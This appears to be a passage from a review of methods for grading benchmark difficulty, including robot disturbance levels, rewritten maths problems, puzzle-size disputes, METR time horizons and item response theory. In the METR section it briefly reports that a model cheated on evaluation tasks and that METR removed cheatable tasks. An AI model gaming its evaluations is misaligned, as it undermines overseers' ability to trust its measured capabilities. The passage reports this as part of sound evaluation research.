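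A level number also means different things for different properties. The arm normally receives 20 commands a second. Levels 1 to 5 change this to 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100, an order that Cui and colleagues deliberately did not arrange by difficulty. Average success was 78.6% at level 3 (50 commands a second) but only 15.3% at level 4 (five commands a second). The command rate alone accounts for about a third of the drop in overall average success between those two levels.

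A model's robustness also depends on the type of disturbance, so the levels do not measure it as a single quality. Averaged over the five levels, the model X-VLA succeeded on 96.8% of attempts when the calibration between camera and arm was wrong, but on only 29.5% when the camera had moved. OFT-Plus, which has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT and extra training on disturbed scenes, did much better than OpenVLA-OFT when the fixed camera moved (78.7% to 59.0%), but the two were within two points of each other on every disturbance that did not involve that camera. All these results come from simulation with one type of arm and one disturbance at a time, whereas a neglected robot may have several faults at once.

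Cui and colleagues left out the most destructive fault they tried. In a pilot, a 0.4-second delay between command and movement cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. However, the surrounding software can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle before asking the model for new commands. Difficulty would have risen steeply across the levels and the tasks would have been solvable, but the scores would have measured that software rather than the model.

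### Rewritten problems

The fourth method replaces the question. In *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns an existing mathematics problem into an "executable specification", which consists of a question with blanks, a generator that fills the blanks with permitted values, and a program that computes the answer. In the paper's simplest example, the original problem is to find how many apples Alice has left if she gives away two of five. The blanks hold the names, the number of apples n and the number given away k. The generator ensures that k is smaller than n, and the program returns n − k.

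A computer can produce any number of variants from this specification, changing the values, names and wording but keeping the calculation. To make a hardened variant, the language model changes the calculation and writes a new answer program. For example, Alice might then buy m more apples, making the answer n − k + m. The program computes the answer, so the language model doesn't have to solve the harder problem it has written. A further version, VeRA-H Pro, generates up to five hardened candidates for each original and keeps the one the same language model ranks as hardest.

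Fresh variants are easier to check than hardened ones. A specification for fresh variants must reproduce the known answer when given the original values. A hardened problem has no known answer, so a language model is shown the program's answer and some altered ones, and the candidate is kept if the model can tell them apart. Six auditors with doctorates in science or mathematics-related fields then solved problems without seeing the code. They accepted all 220 of the fresh competition items they examined, though 11 of these only restated their originals. Of the 2,299 hardened candidates, they accepted 75.4% at first and 95.1% after repairs. Some rejected problems could be read in two ways, some had programs that mishandled boundary cases, and in others the chosen numbers removed the intended difficulty.

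Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models, and the table gives the models' average scores on four sets of problems. The AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, GSM8K contains school word problems, Beyond-AIME contains less widely circulated problems that are at least as hard as the AIME's, and AMO-Bench contains olympiad problems selected to challenge strong models. The hardened scores are for the audited and repaired items.

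| Source | Original | Fresh variants | Hardened | VeRA-H Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | – | – |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | – | – |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | – | – |
| AIME 2024 II (14 problems) | 84.9% | – | 68.7% | 58.6% |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | 59.5% | 55.0% |
| AMO-Bench | 31.8% | – | 44.6% | 40.2% |

If fresh variants are as hard as their originals, the 14-point drop on AIME 2024 must come from the models' familiarity with the originals. Several results support this explanation. All 16 models scored lower, the drop was half as large on the more recent AIME 2025, and scores on the less widely used Beyond-AIME hardly changed. However, a variant can keep the original's calculation and still differ in difficulty. In one failure that Cheng and colleagues describe, a model reused a division into cases that stopped at four, although the new numbers required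 more. The model may have failed because it remembered the original or because the variant is longer. Comparing people's scores on the two versions, when they have seen neither before, would help separate these explanations.

Hardening helped most where the original problems no longer distinguished the best models. On AIME 2024 II, the top four models were within 1.4 points of each other, while on the VeRA-H Pro versions the top four were spread over 11.5 points. The wider spread makes it possible to rank the models, but the ranking is imprecise because the sets are small. With 14 problems and five attempts at each, a model's score rests on 70 answers, so 1.4 points is one answer and 11.5 points is about eight.

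The method failed most clearly on AMO-Bench, where models scored 13 points higher on the supposedly harder problems than on the originals, and still eight points higher when only the hardest new problems were kept. Cheng and colleagues suggest three reasons. The originals were unusually difficult, so similar new problems were likely to be easier. A program has to be able to compute the answer, which favours problems that can be solved by listing every case. And the answer check tends to reject the hardest problems, because the language model that runs it can't recognise their answers. Average scores on hardened problems from all sources moved towards about 57%, so this method can refresh an easy benchmark but cannot yet extend a very hard one.

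### Tuning tasks to a chosen pass rate

When a task generator has many parameters, the benchmark's designer must work out which settings produce easy tasks and which produce hard ones. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find these settings. Its method, BeTaL, starts with a task description, a list of adjustable parameters and a target pass rate for a particular model. In each round, a designer model proposes a value for every parameter, the generator produces a small batch of tasks with answers, and the target model attempts them. The designer model then receives a summary of its earlier settings and their pass rates before it proposes new ones. After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the settings whose pass rate was closest to the target.

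Dsouza and colleagues tried this on three kinds of task, with target pass rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% for OpenAI's o4-mini. In the spatial tasks, a model tracks particles on a board with 5 to 100 squares on each side, and the parameters include how many times the board and the particles move or turn. In the arithmetic tasks, the model looks for a series of operations that turns one number into another. The third kind extends the airline part of τ-bench, with parameters such as the number of passengers, bags and actions.

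When BeTaL used GPT-5 as the designer model, o4-mini's pass rate on a new, larger batch missed the target by an average of 5.3 percentage points on the spatial tasks, 9.0 on arithmetic and 13.2 on the airline tasks. The three alternatives missed by 8.4 to 31.2 points. One was a random search that often returned to variations on its best settings. In the other two, GPT-5 proposed several settings without feedback, and the best was chosen using either trial runs or a statistical model. Each experiment had only three repeats, so the uncertainty is large. On the spatial tasks, BeTaL's average miss of 5.3 ± 12.8 points can't be reliably distinguished from the random search's 8.4 ± 10.5.

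A miss of 13 points matters when two targets are only 15 points apart, such as 75% and 90%. If the 75% batch came out easier than planned and the 90% batch harder, their order could reverse. Some targets were also hard to reach because of how the tasks work. The arithmetic tasks were hardest to tune at the 25% level because of shortcuts. For instance, subtracting a number from itself always gives zero, so very different series of operations can end at the same result.

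Even matching a target pass rate exactly would show only how often o4-mini passes. Dsouza and colleagues found that the levels kept roughly the same order of difficulty for two other models, but the designer model can reach a low pass rate in any way the parameters allow. It might require more actions at one level and more passengers and connecting flights at the next. The two levels would then differ in several ways, and the pass rate alone could not show which differences affected difficulty.

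### Whether a higher setting tests the same ability

A 2025 dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* shows how much can depend on what a higher difficulty setting requires. Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. Beyond a certain size, which differed by model and puzzle, success fell to almost zero. Near that size, the models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues inferred a fundamental limit on how far such models can reason. The models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are now well behind the best systems, so the dispute is relevant here for what it shows about the puzzles.

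One objection was that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The first version of the study used a three-person boat even as the number of pairs grew. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs cannot cross in such a boat, so every model was bound to score zero on those puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a boat for four or more people can carry any number of pairs across, while a smaller boat for k people can carry at most 2k − 1 pairs.

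Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They reply that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings to solve. If so, the impossible puzzles extended the collapse to larger sizes but did not cause it.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, with ten attempts at each. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four holds two pairs, so one pair can escort each of the others across in turn and come back, and nobody is ever separated from their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but they repeat the same two steps. With a boat for three, few safe sequences exist and the solver has to find one. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of this puzzle's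 difficulty unless the boat stays the same size, and even then it works only until the puzzle becomes impossible.

The argument about the Tower of Hanoi concerned the length of the answer. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore allows a complete list of moves for only up to about 12 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed all larger sizes. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, and eight disks take 255 moves, or only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen replies that the models stopped before they had to, and he cites a case in which a model broke off to avoid writing too much. He also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though he says he could not afford enough trials for a firm result. Writing a well-known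 program is also a different task from carrying out hundreds of moves without error.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four disks onward and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Output limits therefore explain at most part of the failures.

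A longer answer also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves. That gives 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and about 0.003% for ten. The results would look like a collapse even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. Lawsen makes a similar calculation with tokens.

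Shojaee and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against such explanations. The first is that models made their first mistakes early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. This counts against a shortage of space, but a steady error rate of one or two moves in a hundred would produce roughly the same result. The second is that the collapse remained when they turned off the random element in DeepSeek-R1's choice of words. That rules out random sampling as the main cause, though a model can make frequent mistakes without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which is harder to reconcile with a steady error rate.

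The number of disks therefore combines at least two demands, knowing the method and carrying it out accurately for a long time. The combined measure may be useful for testing whether an agent can complete a long procedure unaided, but it is ambiguous as a measure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues warn against comparing sizes across puzzles, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi puzzles that need 31 moves but failed a River Crossing puzzle that needs 11.

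### Checks on a series of levels

The simplest check is whether each system's pass rate, and not only the average, falls as the level rises. Cui and colleagues looked at 304 combinations of model, group of tasks and disturbance, leaving out the command rate because its levels have no order. In 222 of them, the success rate never rose from one level to the next. In most of the others, it fell overall but rose slightly at some point. In one group of tasks where the camera position was varied, the model π0 succeeded 43.8% of the time at level 4 and 48.0% at level 5. AMO-Bench fails the check because its hardened problems have a higher pass rate than the originals.

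A small reversal may fall within the margin of error, which is easy to underestimate. Repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. If Cui and colleagues had treated their 168,000 attempts at level 3 as independent, the 95% interval for average success would have been 76.5% to 76.9%. Allowing for the small number of tasks widened it to between 74.2% and 78.9%.

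Designers also need to confirm that tasks are solvable at every level, because impossible tasks make pass rates fall too. The original River Crossing results would have passed a check that looked only for falling pass rates. Confirming that a puzzle is solvable means running a program that solves it. For some of the robot disturbances, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the commands corrected for the fault. These succeeded about as often as on an undisturbed robot, even at level 5.

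Other disturbances required a scripted controller, and its failures turned out to be poor evidence that a task was impossible. It could not confirm 30 of the conditions, but in 29 of them at least one of the tested models did reasonably well, and in the last one models succeeded 20 times. Cui and colleagues had at first excluded such conditions. They found that this raised scores and removed some of the conditions that best distinguished the models, so they put them back. They also found that in 5% of attempts with a disturbed camera, an object needed for the task was almost never in that camera's view. They list those attempts but still count them. (Tasks can also be hard because they are broken, which takes other methods to detect.)

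The remaining check is to change one thing at a time. In River Crossing, Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more, so going from three pairs to four changed both the number of people and the boat's capacity. Lawsen recommends asking for the solution in more than one form, such as a list of moves and a program, which changes the length of the answer but not the puzzle.

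A single setting sometimes changes two things at once, and only further experiments can separate their effects. When the robot arm receives five commands a second instead of 20, the model makes fewer decisions in the time allowed and acts for longer on each camera image. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 10% of its undisturbed rate at this setting. When Cui and colleagues gave it four times as long to finish, it reached 21%. When they kept the original time limit but had it use new images more often, it reached 80%, so most of its difficulty came from acting on old images. The reasons were partly different for π0.5, which already used new images more often. Extra time helped it much more, raising its success from 50% to 80% of the undisturbed rate.

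## Setting levels by human effort and rated demands

Designers can grade a task by how much effort it takes people, which leaves the task itself unchanged. This puts very different tasks, such as fixing a bug and running a machine-learning experiment, on one scale that readers can understand without having seen the tasks. The scale measures difficulty for AI systems only if systems fail more often on the tasks that take people more effort.

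### Early measures of human effort

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 466 questions for AI assistants that can browse the web and read files. Its levels are based on the number of steps and tools annotators recorded using to answer each question. Level 1 questions took up to about five steps and at most one tool, level 2 took roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and level 3 had no limit on either. People correctly answered 94% of level 1 questions and 87% of level 3 questions, although their average time rose from about 7 minutes to 18. GPT-4 with plug-ins correctly answered 30% at level 1 and none at level 3. The step count reflects only the annotator's route to the answer, so a system that finds everything on a single web page may need two steps where the annotator needed nine.

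Security competitions already record how quickly teams solve each task, so a benchmark can use those times to rate difficulty without collecting new data. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes 40 tasks from four such competitions, in which teams break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. It rates each task by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. These times range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the best models of 2024 solved no task with a first solve time above 11 minutes.

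First solve time depends on how many teams entered. If each team's solving time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten hours, the fastest of ten teams will take one hour on average, and the fastest of 100 will take six minutes. Teams may also work on other tasks first while the clock runs, which makes a task look harder than it is.

The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified estimated repair times instead of measuring them. Estimating takes little work because nobody has to do the repair, but 259 of the 500 tasks fell in a single band, 15 minutes to an hour.

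Glazer, Erdil and colleagues (2024) asked the people who wrote the mathematics problems in *FrontierMath* to rate the background a solver needs (from school to research level), the hours an expert would need to find the main idea, and the hours needed to carry it out. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, groups the problems into tiers that start at advanced undergraduate level. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. A tier mainly indicates who could solve a problem rather than how long it takes, since a specialist may finish in an afternoon a problem that most mathematicians would never solve.

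### From human times to a time horizon

METR turned human time into a continuous scale that applies to both tasks and systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 automatically scored tasks in software engineering, machine learning and security. A three-second task for a person is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

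METR first paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that lacked such timings. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task. For tasks with partial scores, they counted a run as a pass if it met a threshold set at roughly human performance.

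The last step fits a curve for each agent:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the task's length, and the fit finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's passes and fails. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. (The curve has the same form as in item response theory, except that the difficulty comes from human times instead of the systems' own results.)

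Suppose the fit gives an agent h = 120 minutes and, with natural logarithms, β = 0.86. For a 30-minute task, log h − log t is log 4, or 1.39. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.19, and σ(1.19) is 0.77. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
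| 8 hours | 23% |

The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long people take, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Tasks that take people equally long can be easy or impossible for an agent, so it doesn't have an even chance of passing every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current estimates, reports that a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

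Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% standard does not show whether a system is reliable, and that the suite can still test systems at 80% or 95%. Kwa and colleagues had already calculated 80% horizons in 2025 to check whether the choice of 50% affected the long-run trend, and METR still publishes them. It does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and be very sensitive to broken ones.

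### The top of the scale in 2026

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on.

The new set of tasks changed the estimates even though the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while a 2023 version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so a horizon describes a system's performance on a particular collection of tasks.

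The estimates are also imprecise near the top of the scale. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

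Suppose, for simplicity, that all 31 long tasks take eight hours and that β stays at 0.86. An agent that passes 55% of them has a horizon of about 10 hours, and one that passes 65% has a horizon of about 16. The second agent passes only three more tasks than the first, and most of the long tasks have estimated lengths.

The problem became much more visible in June 2026, when METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Excluding these runs leaves fewer tasks, and perhaps easier ones. The higher figures are also much longer than most of the tasks take, so they depend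 on the curve keeping its shape where there is little data to test it.

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some tasks depended on judgement, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Longer tasks extend the scale, but it is harder to measure how long people take on them,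 since few people can spend several weeks on a task just to provide one measurement.

### Whose time the scale measures

METR's contractors begin each task without knowing the code or the project. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. At the measured ratios, a maintainer might need only 7 to 24 minutes.

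If this gap is the same factor for every task, it changes the horizons but not the measured rate of progress. Multiplying all human times by ten multiplies every horizon by ten, and a horizon that doubled every seven months still does. If the factor grows with task length, the measured rate changes too. Suppose the recorded time is the true time raised to the power 1.2. Whenever the true horizon doubles, the recorded one grows by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3, so the recorded doubling time is five-sixths of the true one.

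SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Compared with METR's contractors, they may have underestimated the easiest tasks most, which would lower the time horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to these estimates, they found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024.

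Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were an exceedingly small and biased sample. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded, and the method excludes the failures. A task that most people fail can therefore look short if the few who succeed are fast.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to include uncertainty in human times. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. These results support METR's trend more strongly than any single horizon, but the analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long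 tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

Estimates from inside AI companies suggest that AI can handle much shorter tasks in ordinary work than on METR's scale. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and, after his own adjustment for faulty tools and unclear requests, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. His comparison estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Missing context could explain a large part of the gap, since contractors took up to 18 times as long as maintainers. Some of the gap may also come from his comparison figures, which he derives from a general index of AI capability instead of runs on METR's tasks. The company tasks are also messier, and Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

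### Where human and machine difficulty differ

Across METR's original tasks, human time is a good guide to average difficulty. A linear fit of the models' success rate against the logarithm of human time has an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, Kwa and colleagues note that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether equal ratios of human time represent equal increases in difficulty for AI. He reanalysed results from 26 systems on 228 tasks, fitting a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose fairly steadily outside that range. A small improvement in ability therefore raises a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which is almost four doublings. Raising it from 3 minutes to 30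 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This weakens claims about how many times better one system is than another, but not the ranking of systems, since a system with a longer horizon can usually do more. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* likewise argues that benchmark scores in general can rank systems without showing how far apart they are. Fithian proposes publishing diagnostic plots with each horizon so that readers can see where the scale is uneven.

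Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks, sorted by estimated human time. By October 2026, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and, as expected, fewer of the four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%), up from 23% and 13% in March. In a separate breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Task length could explain some of this 54-point gap, but it is far larger than the 11-point gap between the two time bands.

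In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care put into METR's tasks but argues that rating their difficulty by human time is a flawed premise. One example is a programming task with a 3,000-word specification for matching payments across currencies and time zones, which took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. A person spends much of that time reading and typing, which a language model can do very quickly. As an example of a task that is easy for most people but hard for a model, Marcus suggests watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen and discussing its plot sensibly. METR accepts that the scale is specific to its domain. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

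Expert tiers have a similar weakness. When Epoch launched FrontierMath's Tier 4, the best system scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch found many faulty problems and the later score is on a corrected set of 43, but the corrections alone are unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

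A person needs many years of study to get from undergraduate mathematics to research, but that is a poor guide to how long AI systems will take to get from one tier to the next. Some problems are in a high tier because they require background that a system trained on much of the published literature may already have. FrontierMath's checker also compares final answers, so a system can pass without writing the proof that would take up much of a mathematician's time. The rapid rise in scores doesn't show that the tiers were in the wrong order, since the systems may have improved very quickly.

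### Rating each demand separately

Two tasks that each take a person an hour may have little else in common. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each task on 18 demands instead of giving it a single number. Each demand has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven of the demands are abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how much material a task involves and how unusual the task is.

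GPT-4o applied the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, producing a collection called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). A question about a small child's drug dose might get a 3 for applied knowledge, a 2 for calculation and a 0 for spatial reasoning. The ratings come from written descriptions, so a question's level doesn't change with each new group of models, as it would if it were based on pass rates.

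Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and measured how each model's success fell as a demand rose. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much like METR's horizon. A model at level 4 in calculation but level 2 in applied knowledge would probably get the drug question wrong, even though the arithmetic is easy for it.

The profiles can also show which abilities a benchmark requires and how difficult its questions are. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reports that a benchmark of civil service exam questions, intended to test logical reasoning, also requires specialised knowledge. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, has only questions of medium difficulty, which leaves coverage gaps (stretches of the scale without tasks) at both ends.

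Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier for each model on the demand ratings and the model's earlier passes and fails. Given the ratings of a new question, the classifier estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. Microsoft Research puts the accuracy at around 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure should be compared with each model's success rate, because always predicting success for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly would be right 80% of the time. A comparison with methods that worked from the text of the questions is more informative. The demand ratings gave better predictions than those methods, especially when the new questions came from tasks or benchmarks absent from the classifier's training data.

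The method has several limits. A language model assigns the ratings, and it may misjudge questions that also confuse other language models. The classifier needs a model's results on many rated questions, so it can't predict how an untested model will perform. Most of the questions have short written answers, so accurate predictions on them don't establish that the 18 ratings would predict whether an agent can finish a day's work in a large codebase. The rubrics can describe tasks too hard for today's systems, but the collection must also contain enough of those tasks. If the best systems pass nearly every question at the highest levels, ADeLe can only set a lower bound on their ability.

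## Estimating difficulty from model results

Researchers can use human completion times and demand ratings to grade a task before any AI system attempts it. They can also infer a task's difficulty afterward from which systems passed it. This method needs no human solvers or raters and directly measures difficulty for AI systems, but the estimates depend heavily on which systems were tested.

### From failure rates to a common scale

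The simplest estimate of a task's difficulty is its failure rate, but that rate depends on which models tried the task. Suppose a group of weak models fails task X 73% of the time, and a group of strong models fails task Y 27% of the time. Task X has the higher failure rate, but the strong models might rarely fail it.

Item response theory (IRT) separates the two influences by giving each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, b. The one-parameter version assumes that the odds of passing (the probability of a pass divided by the probability of a fail) equal e^(θ − b). One more unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, and one more unit of difficulty divides them by the same number. Solving P/(1 − P) = e^(θ − b) for P gives

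P(pass) = σ(θ − b),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to its time horizons. A model with ability 1 has odds of 2.7 to 1 on a task of difficulty 0, which is a 73% chance of passing. On a task of difficulty 2 its odds are 0.37 to 1, or 27%. If the weak models above have ability −1 and the strong ones have ability 2, task X has difficulty 0 and task Y has difficulty 1, so task Y is the harder one.

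Nobody knows the abilities in advance, so software estimates them together with the difficulties by finding the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. For the same reason, results from two groups of models can be put on one scale only if the groups share some models or tasks.

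When every model attempts every task equally often, the one-parameter version of IRT ranks tasks by failure rate, because its difficulty estimate depends only on how many times a task was passed. In that case, IRT adds an estimate of how far apart the tasks are in difficulty and a predicted pass rate for each model on each task.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used IRT to put difficulty labels on three existing question sets, including the GSM8K word problems. The labels were based on the results of thousands of language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. For programming contests and chess puzzles, the paper used human results and Glicko-2, a player rating system that can treat each attempt as a game between the person and the problem and allows for people improving over time. It also compared IRT models with one to four parameters and found that the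 one-parameter model worked best, with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice questions.

### Discrimination, guessing and the next question

The two-parameter version adds a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)).

If a is 1, two models with abilities 1 and −1 pass a task of difficulty 0 73% and 27% of the time. If a is 3, they pass 95% and 5% of the time, so the task separates them almost completely. If a is 0.2, they pass 55% and 45% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of which model is better.

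Multiple-choice questions need another parameter, c, for the chance of guessing correctly. The formula becomes c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). With four options, c is 0.25, so a model that would otherwise have a 27% chance of passing has a 45% chance.

These parameters can also be used to choose questions to suit each model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from educational testing in which each answer determines the next question. It chooses questions by their Fisher information, which measures how much a result narrows the estimate of ability. In the two-parameter model, Fisher information equals a²P(1 − P). The table gives examples for a model whose current ability estimate is 1.

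| Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |

A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it and the question's discrimination is high. Fluid Benchmarking starts every model on the same question, estimates the model's ability, then asks the most informative remaining question and repeats. It can stop after a fixed number of questions or once the estimate is precise enough. For one model in training, reaching a given precision took from about 20 questions to more than 80.

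Hofmann and colleagues fitted the parameters to the results of 102 models, then tested the method on saved versions of six other models from different points in their training. To check validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another meant to test the same ability. With ten random questions, predictions from ordinary accuracy were off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring ten random questions with IRT reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the three figures were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so adaptive choice hardly improved the predictions. It still halved the fluctuation in scores between successive saved versions.

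The method also detected progress that accuracy did not show. OLMo2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, did not improve consistently over the last 30% of its training, while its estimated ability kept rising. However, different models answer different questions, so any comparison between them relies on the fitted difficulties being right.

### How the mix of tasks can decide a ranking

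Most benchmarks give every task the same weight and report one average. The ranking of models can then depend on how many easy and hard tasks the designers included, as in this invented example.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average if 90% are easy | Average if 50% are easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |

Model A has a higher average than model B when more than 80% of the tasks are easy, and a lower one when fewer are. Both averages are correct, but they describe different workloads. If a benchmark publishes pass rates by difficulty level, users can calculate the average for the mix of work they expect.

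Models with similar average scores can perform differently at particular difficulty levels. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five models, each on one of the five difficulty levels of the MATH problem set, and tested every model on all five levels. The averages were nearly identical, but the best model on each level was the one trained on it, and its lead over the others grew sharply with difficulty. Part of that lead may come from memorization, since each model had trained on the same problems used to test it on its own level.

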